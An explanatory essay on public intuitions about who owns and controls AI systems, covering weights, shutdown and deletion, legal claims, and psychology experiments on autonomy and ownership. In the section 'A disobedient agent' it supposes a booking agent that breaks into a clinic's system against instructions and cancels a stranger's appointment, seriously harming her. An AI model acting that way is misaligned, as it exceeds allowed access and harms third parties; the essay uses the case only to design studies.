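# Public intuitions about ownership and control of autonomous AI systems

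## What owning and controlling an AI system means

Public intuitions about AI ownership are the everyday judgements people make about who owns an AI system and what the owner may do with it. These judgements are of practical interest to researchers because companies routinely alter, retrain and shut down the AI systems they build, much as they would any other product. People may accept this for a spreadsheet but hesitate over a system that makes plans, carries them out and talks about itself.

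People judge who owns something without consulting the law. In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, Boyer (2022) traces intuitions like "this is hers" to two mental systems, one that handles competition over resources and one that handles cooperation. He applies the model to land and goods, but also to seats on a bus and places in a queue, which people claim without legal title. Intuitive ownership can therefore differ from legal ownership, and both are unsettled for AI.

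### The parts of ownership

In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré divided ownership into eleven parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* sets out. An owner may possess the thing, use it, manage who else uses it, keep the income from it, and consume or destroy it. The owner is safe from expropriation, holds the thing without a time limit, can transfer it, and gets it back when a lease or other lesser claim runs out. The other two parts are burdens. The owner must not use the thing harmfully, and creditors can take it for unpaid debts. Altering a thing is not listed separately and falls somewhere between managing it and consuming part of it. This makes the list awkward to apply to AI, because developers routinely alter their systems.

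Philosophers disagree about whether the list adds up to a single idea. Bundle theorists hold that property is whatever set of entitlements the law grants in a given case, so the word "owner" conveys little by itself. Their opponents reply that in many countries, owners of movable objects such as umbrellas and cars hold nearly the full set. The bundle view is probably more useful for studying opinion, because people can grant a developer some entitlements and withhold others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives two examples of how owners' rights vary. The owner of a steel factory may close it, even if that badly hurts the workers and the town. The owner of a building in a historic district may use it as a home, a shop or a hotel, but may not demolish it.

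Ownership is a recognised claim over a thing that normally includes the rights to use, alter, sell and destroy it and to exclude others from it, along with responsibility for harm it does. That responsibility is less closely tied to ownership than it seems. Most later theorists drop the ban on harmful use from Honoré's list of the features of ownership, arguing that everyone has a duty not to harm others, whether or not they are owners. For AI, it still makes sense to keep the rights and the responsibility together, because a company that claims the right to alter a system as its owner can expect others to hold it responsible for the damage. Control is the practical ability or the authority to direct, restrict, alter or stop a system. A person can control something without owning it, as when a hired driver controls a lorry or a safety regulator grounds an airline's planes.

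### Who holds what

Suppose a warehouse firm subscribes to an AI agent, a system that takes a goal and works through the steps by itself, and connects it to a robot in its warehouse. "The AI" could then refer to at least four things, and different parties hold them.

An AI system's weights are the stored numbers that make up the model. The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2024) describes a finished model as two files, a simple one that sets out how the model runs and a much larger one containing the weights. The weights do nothing until other software carries out the billions of operations they specify, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Some developers keep their weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet ("closed weights"). Others publish them ("open weights"), so anyone with suitable hardware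 can download, run and change the model.

A running copy of a model starts when a computer loads the weights and begins handling requests. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes developers running their models on rented chips and in shared data centres, from stored versions that stay the same across millions of requests. The developer may hold the weights while another company owns the machines. Many copies can also run from one set of weights at once, so the model behind the warehouse agent may also be drafting letters for a law firm.

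The warehouse firm holds an account, which is permission to use the model on the developer's terms, and the developer can withdraw that permission. Henderson and Lemley recount how OpenAI banned a developer's account after a political committee used OpenAI's model to build a talking "clone" of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI's terms assign to the customer whatever rights the company has in the model's output. Google's terms for its open-weight Gemma models disclaim any rights in the output and make users solely responsible for it.

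Ownership is easiest to settle for the robot itself, which is a movable object like a car. The firm that bought it can sell or scrap it, and scrapping it does not affect the model's weights. If the developer closes the firm's account, however, the firm still owns the robot but loses access to the model that made it useful.

### Changing, stopping and erasing

People use "turning off" and "deleting" loosely, and the difference matters a good deal when a survey asks whether a company may do it.

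| Action | What happens | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | The developer or user changes how the system behaves, through new instructions, a removed tool, an added filter or altered weights | Yes, by restoring the earlier version, if someone kept it |
| Retraining | Further training on new data changes the weights themselves | Only by reloading a saved copy of the old weights |
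| Shutdown | Running copies stop; the stored weights remain | Yes, by restarting, though any unsaved work in progress is gone |
| Retirement | The company withdraws the model from use | Yes, for as long as the company keeps the weights |
| Deletion | Someone erases the stored weights | No, unless another copy survives |

Retraining is one form of modification. It continues the original training process, which starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts its data better. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of customisation removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT, and other work in which removing 3% of a model's weights could have the same effect. The cost or size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much it will alter the system.

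Retiring an AI model usually isn't final. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires models to free capacity for new ones and hopes at some point to make past models publicly available again. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Retirement at Anthropic normally ends public access, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that Opus 3 stayed available to paying users as an exception. The preservation of these models depends on one company's promise and is not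 guaranteed if that company closes.

Deletion is the only step that can't be undone, because training is partly random and a second run would not produce the same weights. A developer can also lose the ability to delete a model. After copies of Meta's Llama weights spread online, Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting them, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the requests. Meta could no longer delete the model or stop other people from running it, whatever it still owned.

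### The developer's legal claims

The law only partly supports a developer's claim to own an AI system. Copyright covers the computer code around a model, according to *Developing and protecting AI systems* by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Whether it also covers the model's weights is harder to settle.

Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably fall outside copyright in the United States. The US Copyright Office requires a human to exercise creative control over a work and form its expressive elements. A developer picks the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Weights are also functional, and US copyright excludes systems and methods of operation. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because object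 code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their reasoning seems right, but their conclusion is a prediction about what courts will do. The law firm Dreyfus (2026) says the status of weights in Europe is also uncertain, for lack of case law.

Trade-secret law fits closed models better. Under the US test, as described in an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the information must draw economic value from not being generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer can plausibly meet both conditions if it guards its model's weights, but not if it publishes them. Even if the weights stay secret, a rival can train a new model on the old one's answers, a practice called distillation. Sarah Tishler, a litigator, told the *New York Times* that it is unclear whether distillation breaks US trade-secret law, in comments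 that appear on the site of her firm, Beck Reed Riden. Courts have not explicitly decided the question.

Developers use contracts to forbid customers from building competing models. These terms bind only people who agreed to them, so they don't bind a stranger who finds a model's answers posted online. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce all the terms even against customers.

Other people may also have claims on what is inside the model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) examines whether weights that can reproduce a copyrighted text contain a copy of it. A German court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT did contain copies of song lyrics. A British court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, and American courts have not yet considered the question. If other courts adopted the German view, making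 or copying such a model could infringe someone else's copyright, even if no user ever asked for the copyrighted text.

These claims all run against other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point with a car: to say that Bob has property in it is mainly to say what everyone else owes Bob. Copyright and trade-secret law restrain rivals, thieves and customers. They place little restraint on a developer that wants to retrain or erase its own closed model, and the developer's power to do so comes mostly from holding the only copies. A member of the public who objects to the erasure is therefore raising something that this body of law barely touches. (Whether an AI system could itself be a person in law is a separate matter.)

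### What people see in the machine

Whether people see an AI system as property, like a steel factory, or as something with a claim of its own may depend on the kind of mind they see in it. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for attributing a mind to something, whatever that thing is actually like.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known account of how people judge mental capacities, which has two dimensions. Gray and colleagues statistically grouped people's ratings of mental capacities that rose and fell together, and found two main groups. "Experience" includes capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while "agency" includes self-control, morality, memory and recognising other people's emotions. An observer can rate a machine high on one and low on the other. For example, most people would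 presumably say a chess program can plan but can't feel pain. Later researchers have proposed accounts with one, three or five dimensions, so the two-way split is best treated as a convenient simplification.

Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with these two:

- *Autonomy*, in the ownership experiments, is a description that researchers write into a story: the being makes its own decisions, can resist instructions and is responsible for its actions. Agency is what readers then perceive in it.
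- *Sentience* is the capacity to have good or bad experiences. People can perceive it where it is absent and miss it where it is present.
- *Moral standing* means counting morally for one's own sake.

Many people base moral standing on sentience, but a review by Harris and Anthis, which Anthis and colleagues cite, found that moral concern for AI rises when people perceive it as autonomous, and also when they perceive a human-like appearance, a mind or a verbal response to harm. This makes experiments that vary only autonomy harder to interpret. Readers told that a robot makes its own decisions may also imagine that it has feelings, and either belief could make them less willing to call it property.

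### Three questions about an owned machine

Studies of AI and ownership often conflate three questions: whether someone owns the system, whether it is right for anyone to own it, and what the owner may do with it.

Whether something may be owned is a separate question from what its owner may do with it. Enslaved people had legal owners, but owning them was wrong; Boyer counts slavery among the cases that a theory of ownership intuitions has to explain. A historic building can have an undisputed owner who still may not demolish it. Someone who believes that a being can belong to itself (the idea of self-ownership) will object to anyone else owning it, and to its destruction only as a consequence. Someone else may accept that a company owns a robot and still think it wrong to wipe the robot's memory.

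A respondent who agrees that a robot "belongs to" its maker has therefore answered the first question, and perhaps the second, depending on how she understood the phrase. She has not said whether the maker may retrain it. Answering "no" to ownership also doesn't settle whether anyone may switch the system off. Police can stop drivers without owning them, and a person could want a firm off-switch on an AI system that she thinks nobody should own.

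## Why people think some beings cannot be owned

Most people think a person can own a dog but not a neighbour. Psychologists disagree about why, and their explanations, which they developed for humans and animals, lead to quite different expectations about AI systems.

### Boyer's two systems

Boyer thinks people have no mental rules specifically about ownership. In his model, the intuition that a shovel is Anna's comes from mental systems for competition and cooperation, which also serve other purposes. The competition system tracks who is likely to compete for what. *Ownership and Willingness to Compete for Resources* (Friedman, 2023) explains that observers register how often they have seen Anna with the shovel, whether she has defended it and whether she has modified it. These cues give them a rough sense of how strongly she is tied to it. A strong tie can lead them to expect that she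 would fight for the shovel, and also to feel that she owns it.

The second system explains why people usually leave each other's shovels alone. People respect the claims of those they consider members of their cooperative community, and they expect others to do the same. Because ties and respect both come in degrees, the model accounts well for partial claims. For example, squatters can have some rights to land that nobody thinks they own.

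Friedman calls the model a major advance but doubts that it predicts people's intuitions correctly. Young children say that people own things they don't like or want, which those people would presumably not fight for. If Anna is trying to catch a butterfly, and Beth sees this and catches it first, adults and children typically say the butterfly is Beth's, though it is far from clear that they think Beth would fight harder for it. Friedman also thinks it would take too much mental effort to track everyone's dealings with every object. This objection seems weaker, since people might only track dealings with things worth competing for.

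He suggests that people may instead use rules about ownership, such as "whoever makes a thing owns it", that sometimes contradict each other. A person could feel that a company owns an AI system because the company made it, and also that nobody can own something that makes its own decisions. If so, people may give inconsistent answers about AI even when they understand the question.

### The moral circle

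Boyer explains why people stopped accepting slavery in terms of the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. Defenders of slavery described enslaved people as essentially different from full human beings. On Boyer's account, abolitionists opposed this view by widening the circle to include enslaved people, which didn't require a new idea of ownership.

Starmans (2023), in *Autonomy, the moral circle, and the limits of ownership*, replies that being inside the moral circle is different from being unownable. When researchers ask people to rank others by moral standing, family and friends come first, followed by other humans, animals and plants. Murderers and child molesters come last, below chickens and bees. One poll found that about a third of British pet owners would keep their pet over their romantic partner. Yet people are comfortable owning pets and don't usually think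 anyone can own a murderer.

This is a good objection if the moral circle measures how much people care. Boyer could answer that his second system concerns cooperation. A dog can't agree to respect anyone's property, however much people love the dog, whereas a murderer can make and break agreements. That answer would deal with the counterexample, but it would also make Boyer's model more like Starmans's own proposal, because making and keeping agreements requires a capacity to decide for oneself.

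### Belonging to oneself

Starmans proposes that people see autonomous beings as owning themselves, so no one else can own them. In a 2016 study by Starmans and Ori Friedman, adults who read vignettes were less likely to say that a buyer owned a human, robot or alien described as autonomous. The exception was a man who willingly sold himself, whom adults judged to belong to the buyer. Self-ownership explains this exception, since owners can normally give up what they own.

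The idea that people own themselves is much older than the experiments. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that every man has "a Property in his own Person", to which nobody else has any right. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, argued that every man belongs to himself and can lose that ownership only by committing a crime.

Lockean critics object that Boyer's model links an agent to a thing but assumes the agent already has a sense of itself as someone who can make claims. The critics trace that sense to the brain's monitoring of the body. They point out that after a stroke in the right side of the brain, some people briefly deny that their left arm belongs to them. On this view, a sense of owning one's body comes first and then extends to tools and land. Nancekivell and Pesowski (2023), in *Ownership as an extension of self*, also argue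 that the extended self is a likelier basis for ownership psychology than Boyer's two systems.

Boyer (2023), in *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences*, answers that researchers have already documented competition and cooperation independently, whereas his critics have postulated an extra mechanism just to explain ownership. His theory is simpler, but this doesn't show that self-ownership plays no part in people's judgements. The evidence about the brain doesn't show that his critics are right either, because feeling that a limb is your own is different from believing that nobody may buy you. In the rubber hand illusion, for example, an experimenter tricks someone into feeling that a rubber hand is her own, but she doesn't conclude that she has a right to keep it.

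If self-ownership depends on feeling one's own body, a software agent has no obvious claim to it, but if it depends on making one's own decisions, people might extend it to a sufficiently independent machine. Locke also held that labour gives people a claim to what they work on, so a developer could cite him to support owning an AI they built.

### What children say

Young children's judgments are useful evidence because children have had less time to learn not to describe people as property. In 2020, Julia Espinosa and Starmans published three experiments on animal ownership, which Cognition Today's *Kids reason that Caged Animals are Owned but Free ones aren’t* describes in detail. In the first, 94 children aged five to eight saw pictures of a person in a backyard with a familiar wild animal, such as a bear or an owl. The children were much more likely to think the person owned the animal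 if it was in a cage than if it was in the open.

The second experiment replaced the person with an alien and the bear with an invented creature, so that children couldn't rely on what they knew about bears. The result was the same. The third removed the cage, in case children had learned from circuses that owned animals live in cages. The experimenters put a tall fence around the yard and told 81 children whether the creature could jump or fly out. Most thought that creatures that could escape were far less owned than those that couldn't.

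Starmans reverses this last result in the commentary, writing that children were more likely to consider an animal owned if it could escape. This is almost certainly a slip, because Starmans and Friedman (2023) report in *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* that children considered an animal owned only if it was caged or trapped, and the reversed result would count against the theory Starmans defends in the commentary.

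The animal experiments only partly support that theory. A cage limits what a bear can do without changing its ability to make decisions, so the children may have been responding more to the homeowner's control than to the animal's autonomy. An AI system can easily be both autonomous and under its developer's control. For example, it could make elaborate plans of its own while running on a computer that the developer has cut off from the internet.

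In Starmans and Friedman's first experiment, 104 children aged four to seven and 101 American adults saw pictures of animals and humans and answered the question "does anyone own this?"

| Picture | Adults who said yes | Children who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic animals | 96% | 88% |
| Wild animals | 9% | 34% |
| Human children | 35% | 69% |
| Human adults | 11% | 48% |

The children did no better than chance when asked whether human adults have owners, but most thought that human children do. Parents who were watching often told the experimenter that they had never taught their children this.

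In a second experiment, researchers asked 62 children who the owner was. The children said that parents owned their children in 86% of answers, but that teachers owned their students in only 28%, even though teachers also tell children what to do. Only 34% of answers said that children owned their parents, so the children were not just describing family ties as ownership.

The third experiment tested autonomy directly, with 40 children aged five to seven. Half heard about a boy whose mother lived with him and made the decisions. The other half heard about a boy who lived by himself next door to his mother and made all his own decisions. In the first group, 89% said the mother owned her son, compared with 52% in the second. The second group was split almost evenly, so the boy's autonomy seems to have made them unsure. Starmans's commentary overstates this result when it describes the independent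 child as "not seen as owned".

The independent boy also had a separate house, and children often infer that people own what is on their land. Starmans and Friedman reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because children deny that people own free animals in their yards and don't think that they themselves own the parents they live with. Children may also think parents own what they create. This would help explain why parents count as owners and teachers don't, but it can't explain the difference between the two versions of the story in the third experiment, because the mother had created her son in both. Autonomy remains the best single explanation of the results, though the direct test was small and not preregistered.

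### People who lack autonomy

Babies and some adults with severe mental disabilities can't make decisions for themselves, yet most adults firmly deny that such people can be owned. Autonomy therefore can't be all that matters in these judgments. Starmans argues that modern adults, at least in Western societies, also hold an overriding principle that people can't be owned unless they choose to be. In her view, they consider owning a person conceptually impossible as well as wrong.

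The principle fits the answers, but if it is right, autonomy explains little about why people think humans can't be owned. The best evidence that autonomy still matters is that 35% of adults' answers gave human children an owner, compared with 11% for human adults. Starmans and Friedman also suggest that adults may think of children as owned but be unwilling to admit it. This is hard to test by asking about ownership, because a "yes" would support the theory and a "no" could be put down to reluctance. They suggest asking about consequences instead, such as whether people think parents have the same rights over children as owners have over pets. Pet owners' rights are also limited, since an owner can't simply decide to destroy a pet.

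Slavery is harder for the autonomy account to explain. Tushnet (1975) quotes an 1821 ruling in which the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a white person could be indicted for murdering a slave. The court said the law treated slaves as property in some respects and as men in others, and considered them capable of crimes because they were rational beings. In the ownership experiments, "autonomous" partly means being responsible for one's actions. The judges accepted that enslaved people were responsible in this way and still treated them as property. *Some Meanings of Slavery and Emancipation* also rejects the idea that slaveholders who treated people like animals literally saw them as animals, except perhaps in extreme cases and for brief periods.

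Starmans attributes abolition to a growing recognition that enslaved people had the same capacity for autonomy as their enslavers. She may be right that recognising the full capacity mattered, but slaveholding societies had evidently recognised some of it and kept people enslaved anyway. Brace writes in *The Politics of Slavery* that enslavers tried to convince themselves that others could be both person and property. The ruling doesn't fit the moral-circle account much better, since it protected enslaved people's lives without freeing them. People seem able to see autonomy in a being, grant it some moral standing, and still own it when they have strong reasons to.

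The rule that people can't be owned doesn't cover machines, so if Starmans is right, autonomy should affect judgements about machines more than judgements about humans. But autonomy might make no difference for machines if people think of anything manufactured as property.

### A disobedient agent

Suppose a company builds a software agent to book medical appointments for its clients and tells it never to touch anyone else's bookings. The agent gets into a clinic's system anyway and cancels a stranger's appointment to free the slot for a client. The stranger's treatment is delayed, and she becomes seriously ill. Does the company still own the agent?

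According to the autonomy account, people who think the agent decided to ignore its instructions should be less willing to say that the company owns it, while those who see a software fault should be as willing as before. The stranger's illness shouldn't matter by itself, so an agent that harmed her while following orders should seem just as ownable as a harmless, obedient one. The experiment with the independent boy suggests that disobedience would leave many people unsure about ownership, without convincing them that the company has no claim. The animal experiments suggest that the company's claim would look stronger again if the company could easily cut off the agent's access.

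On the moral-circle account, people's views on owning an agent depend on whether they include it among the beings that matter morally, so its disobedience is largely irrelevant. Most people who never included it would still regard it as property. Those who did might care less about it after reading about the harm to the stranger, which would make it seem more ownable. Starmans's example of murderers is a reason to doubt this last step, because people despise murderers without treating them as property.

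Another idea is that ownership marks who must answer for harm. When a dog bites a passer-by, people ask whose dog it is because they want someone to pay. The appointment agent has no money and can't apologise in a way that would help the stranger. On this view, the harm should make people insist more firmly that the agent belongs to the company, and the company's protest that the agent disobeyed would sound like an excuse. People would become less inclined to say the company owns the agent only if they came to hold the agent itself responsible.

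The last and simplest explanation is that people assume human-made things have owners. Nicholson's *Young Children Think Differently about Ownership* reports that children as young as three think human-made objects have owners and natural ones such as pinecones don't. If adults apply the same assumption to software, they would think someone owns the agent because someone made it, regardless of its disobedience or the stranger's illness. They would then identify the company as the owner by the rule that makers own what they make.

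A story in which the agent both disobeys and hurts someone is a poor test of these ideas, because the disobedience and the harm could push judgements in opposite directions and cancel out. Researchers would need to vary them separately, with one agent that disobeys harmlessly and another that causes harm while obeying.

They would also need to ask about shutdown separately from ownership, because disobedience could weaken the company's claim to own the agent but strengthen the case for switching it off. Douglass's version of self-ownership allows for this, since he thought a man could lose his claim to himself by committing a crime.

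## Experiments on autonomy and the ownership of robots

Starmans and Friedman (2016) tested whether a robot's ability to make its own decisions affects people's judgments about who owns it, or whether people regard every manufactured thing as property. They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants read short stories in which someone either paid for or created a human, an alien, a robot or a human-like biological creation. The researchers described the being as autonomous in some versions and not in others. Participants judged whether the person in the story owned the being, and how acceptable it was to pay for it and keep it.

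Participants were less likely to say that someone owned the being if it was autonomous, for all four kinds of being. Many may still have thought that the autonomous robot had an owner, since the result only compares two versions of a story. But evidently not everyone thinks that building or buying a robot is enough to own it.

Autonomy also affected judgements about humans, which is hard to reconcile with Starmans's view that modern adults follow an overriding rule against owning people. Under such a rule, a man who can't decide for himself should seem just as impossible to own as a man who can. Participants did judge humans less ownable than the other beings, whatever their autonomy, so being human matters separately, but it seems to be a strong consideration rather than an absolute bar. A robot doesn't have that protection, so any doubts people have about owning one must come from something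 else, such as its autonomy.

### Why intelligence and emotion made no difference

The researchers also varied other mental capacities. Starmans and Friedman report that sophisticated intelligence, a wide range of emotions and the use of language had no effect on ownership judgements. In a separate summary, Starmans also lists reflection and self-awareness, and says that only autonomy had a significant effect.

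Starmans and Friedman argue that autonomy conflicts with ownership because an owner decides what happens to her property, and a being that decides for itself competes with her for that role. Intelligence or emotion alone doesn't create this conflict. A sheepdog is intelligent and has feelings, but the farmer still decides where it sleeps and whether to sell it.

People notice a chatbot's language, apparent intelligence and emotional expression most. If the results carry over to AI, giving a chatbot a warmer voice shouldn't make users doubt who owns it, but advertising an agent as making its own decisions might.

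The finding that emotion and intelligence don't matter is less certain than the finding that autonomy does. A description can fail to change people's answers because the trait is irrelevant or because the description is too weak. The autonomy description made several claims about the being, so a sentence or two about its emotions may not have been a fair comparison.

### What readers add to the story

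People who read that a machine has one mental capacity tend to assume it has others. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) measured the strength of this tendency in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They didn't ask about ownership, but their experiments help interpret the 2016 results because they varied autonomy and sentience separately.

Their participants, all American adults, read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on, drops its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. In the other version, Corion can't turn itself on and stays off until someone needs another calculation.

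The 254 participants in this experiment rated Corion's autonomy at about 75 out of 100 in the first version and 12 in the second, so the description had the intended effect. But those who read about the autonomous Corion also rated its sentience about 30 points higher, although the text hadn't mentioned feelings. In a second experiment, 256 new participants read that Corion either felt intense pleasure at the breeze or felt nothing. The version with feelings raised ratings of Corion's autonomy by about 37 points.

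The 2016 study also described beings with a wide range of emotions, and these descriptions didn't lower ownership judgements. This finding counts against a potentially serious objection to the study, that readers were reluctant to call an autonomous robot property because they assumed it had feelings. If imagined feelings were behind the effect of autonomy, feelings described in the story should have had an effect too.

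The second Corion experiment raises a puzzle, though. If describing a machine's feelings makes it seem much more autonomous, and autonomy makes it less ownable, then the emotional beings in the 2016 study should also have seemed somewhat less ownable. The most likely explanation is that Corion's emotions were described far more vividly. The description included moods ranging from "feeling mildly irritated to feeling intensely excited" and unlimited senses. Another possibility is that people withhold ownership only when a story explicitly says that the being makes its own decisions. Researchers could test these explanations by asking participants how autonomous the being seemed and checking whether those ratings predict their answers about ownership, as Starmans and Friedman recommend for future work.

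### Metal and flesh

Unexpectedly, the study's participants were less likely to say that someone owned a created being if it had mechanical parts than if it had biological ones.

One would expect the opposite, because even young children assume that human-made objects have owners, and a robot is more obviously human-made than a flesh-and-blood creature is. The rule that makers own what they make applies equally to both beings, since an inventor made each of them.

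Perhaps participants compared the biological creation to an animal and were used to people owning animals. They may also have pictured the robot as an android from a film, since fictional robots often rebel against their makers. Neither explanation has direct support. Readers also have different expectations about what robots and biological creatures can do and where they came from, so the two differ in more than their materials. A better test would keep the being's abilities and inventor the same and change only what it is made of.

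Until someone runs that test, the comparison is a poor basis for claims about AI. It does count against the idea that people think robots can obviously be owned, whatever the robots are like, but the effect of autonomy on judgements about robots is better evidence against it.

### A man who sells himself

In the fourth experiment, which was only about humans, a man sells himself, his child or an unrelated man. Starmans and Friedman report that adults thought the buyer owned the man who had sold himself but did not own the unrelated man. The adults' answers about the child fell in between.

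The man who sells himself can presumably make decisions as well as the unrelated man can. If autonomy by itself made a being unownable, participants should have denied that anyone owned either man. The difference in their judgments about the two men therefore fits the self-ownership account better.

Some participants may have used "owns" loosely. Football fans say a club has bought a player when they mean he has agreed to play for it. A participant who said the buyer owned the man might likewise have meant only that the man had made a bargain and owed the buyer something. Asking participants what the buyer could do next, such as sell the man to someone else, would help separate the two meanings.

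The father who sells his child is the closest counterpart to an AI developer. He helped create the child and has authority over him, but the child may have a claim of his own. Starmans and Friedman suggest that adults were unsure whether a father could legitimately sell his son. People might be similarly unsure about a company selling a system they regard as autonomous, though the rule against owning humans makes selling a child harder to accept than selling a machine.

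It is also unclear whether a robot's consent to being owned would count, because its developer influences what it will agree to by training it. If a robot said it was happy to belong to its manufacturer, people might give this no more weight than the consent of a man whose buyer had brainwashed him.

To own itself, a robot would also have to be able to own things. Starmans and Friedman cite research in which young children accepted that robots can own things but denied that inanimate objects can. In other research they cite, five- and six-year-olds thought that people who are asleep, in a coma or tied up no longer own their belongings. By that logic, a robot would stop owning itself whenever someone switched it off. Adults don't think that people lose ownership when they fall asleep, but they might well think that a machine does when it has no power.

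### Not owned, but fine to keep

Autonomy changed people's answers about ownership but not how acceptable they thought it was to pay for the being and keep it. This may be the most important result for AI, because it distinguishes two judgements that are easy to confuse.

The 2016 results suggest that if a woman bought a household robot that made its own decisions, people would be less inclined to say she owned it than if it only followed commands. They would be no more inclined to object to her paying for it or keeping it in her house. This seems strange, since possessing a thing and paying for it are a large part of what owning usually involves. The participants seem to have judged ownership by what the robot is, and acceptability by how the woman behaved.

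The same separation appeared when the being was human. Starmans and Friedman note that people have used a supposed lack of autonomy to defend owning others. Aristotle argued that some people were natural slaves, incapable of governing themselves, and plantation owners in the American South justified slavery by calling enslaved people "unfit for freedom". Participants in 2016 accepted part of this reasoning, in that they were more likely to say that someone owned a man if he lacked autonomy, but they didn't think it any more acceptable to try to own him.

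This result warrants caution for two reasons. Nearly everyone condemns buying a human, and most people presumably see nothing wrong with buying a robot. If the answers were already close to the ends of the scale, autonomy had little room to change them. Failing to find a difference also doesn't establish that there is none. Still, the same participants' judgements of ownership did change, so the stories weren't too dull or unclear to influence them.

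The experiments with Corion suggest that autonomy has some moral weight when researchers ask about treatment instead of purchase. Participants who read about the autonomous version agreed more strongly that AI systems deserve decent treatment, by about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale. The items included whether it is wrong to physically damage a robot or AI without its consent. Someone can consistently think it is acceptable to buy a robot but wrong to damage it, just as most people accept buying dogs but object to hurting them.

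The autonomous Corion also made people feel about half a point more threatened by AI, on a similar scale, but had no significant effect on their support for banning advanced AI. Across all their experiments, Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy increased the sense of threat more than sentience did, while sentience increased moral concern more. Seeing a system as autonomous could therefore make people slightly more protective of it and also slightly more afraid of it.

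None of this is evidence about retraining, deletion or shutdown, because paying for a being and keeping it don't change the being. A participant who thought that the woman could keep her robot but didn't own it might object to the woman erasing its memory, or might think that a machine nobody owns especially needs an off-switch. The 2016 questions can't distinguish these views.

### Which part of autonomy mattered

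Starmans and Friedman describe autonomy in the 2016 stories as a combination of making decisions, choosing whether to follow instructions and being responsible. Because the stories presented all three together, the study can't show which of them made people doubt that the being had an owner.

This hardly matters for humans, since most adults have all three, but current AI systems can have one without the others. A coding agent may choose every step of a long task and still stop when its user tells it to. If something goes wrong, people may hold the user or the developer responsible and not think to blame the agent.

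Something can resist its owner's control and still be owned. A safe still belongs to its owner when she has forgotten the code and can't open it. A cat is a harder case because it makes its own decisions and ignores most instructions, yet it has an owner too. But a cat doesn't have to answer for what it does, and it probably can't reflect on whether to follow its desires. Either limit could explain why a cat can still be owned.

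Responsibility isn't enough to rule out ownership either. A company makes decisions through its managers and answers for them in court, yet people don't find it odd that shareholders own it. The comparison is limited, because a company isn't a single agent with a mind. Responsibility is also a strange thing to include in a description of a robot's mind, because saying that others typically hold the robot responsible describes how society treats it. A reader could reasonably infer that robots in this society have the standing of persons, and might deny that anyone owns the robot for that reason alone.

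The experiment with the independent boy offers some evidence that making decisions matters by itself, since the researchers don't mention blame or accountability in their summary of his story. But his separate house makes the experiment an imperfect test.

When Pauketat and colleagues asked people what autonomy meant, they mentioned independence, freedom, decision-making and control. Another group, asked to rank capacities, associated autonomy with free will, self-control, changing one's goals and making one's own choices. The examples the researchers give don't include being responsible. The 2016 description may therefore include more than people ordinarily mean by the word, so a system the public calls "autonomous" might not produce the same effect.

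Separating the parts would take eight versions of the story, one for each combination. The most useful version for AI would have a robot that makes its own decisions but always obeys an instruction to stop, because developers generally want to build systems like that and the theory doesn't give a clear prediction about them. The robot's obedience should restore the owner's claim if people think ownership depends on having the final say, but not if they think a being stops being property once it decides things for itself.

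### From robots to chatbots

A brief search found no study of the same question for chatbots or software agents, and no independent replication of the 2016 study. The later work with children supports the same theory, but it is by the same researchers.

The lack of studies elsewhere matters because people in other societies may not connect ownership with autonomy so closely. Starmans and Friedman discuss Kopytoff's argument that in most societies, though not in the modern West, the opposite of slavery was citizenship, not autonomy. In some places enslaved people could own property and even enslave others. Starmans and Friedman reply that enslaved people still had little autonomy, because others could force them to work. But if Kopytoff is right, people in some cultures might care less about whether a robot makes its own decisions than about whether it has a recognised place in the community.

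Another difficulty is that the researchers told participants the robot was autonomous. People who use a chatbot have to judge its autonomy for themselves, and they see little of it. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated the agency of AI systems no higher than that of chickens, which people readily own.

People also seem to judge the parts of autonomy separately when they think about real chatbots. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people respond to apologies from chatbots, reports that participants saw a moderate amount of agency in them, with an average rating of 3.77, and gave an average rating of 2.53 on a different questionnaire about whether chatbots control and are responsible for their own decisions and actions. The ratings aren't directly comparable because the questionnaires differ, but the comments show how someone can accept that a chatbot does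 things without holding it responsible. One participant called chatbots "nothing more than an elaborate set of code", and some participants placed responsibility with the humans behind the AI. Such people may agree that a chatbot chooses its words and still see no reason to doubt that its developer owns it.

The stories would also need changes. Someone who buys a robot gets an object, but someone who pays for a chatbot usually gets an account, so participants would say the customer doesn't own the chatbot for reasons unrelated to its autonomy. The versions in which someone creates the being are a better model, since developers create their systems, but participants would still need to know whether the question was about the weights, one running copy or the whole product. A chatbot also has no body, so people may be less likely to think of it as a manufactured object.

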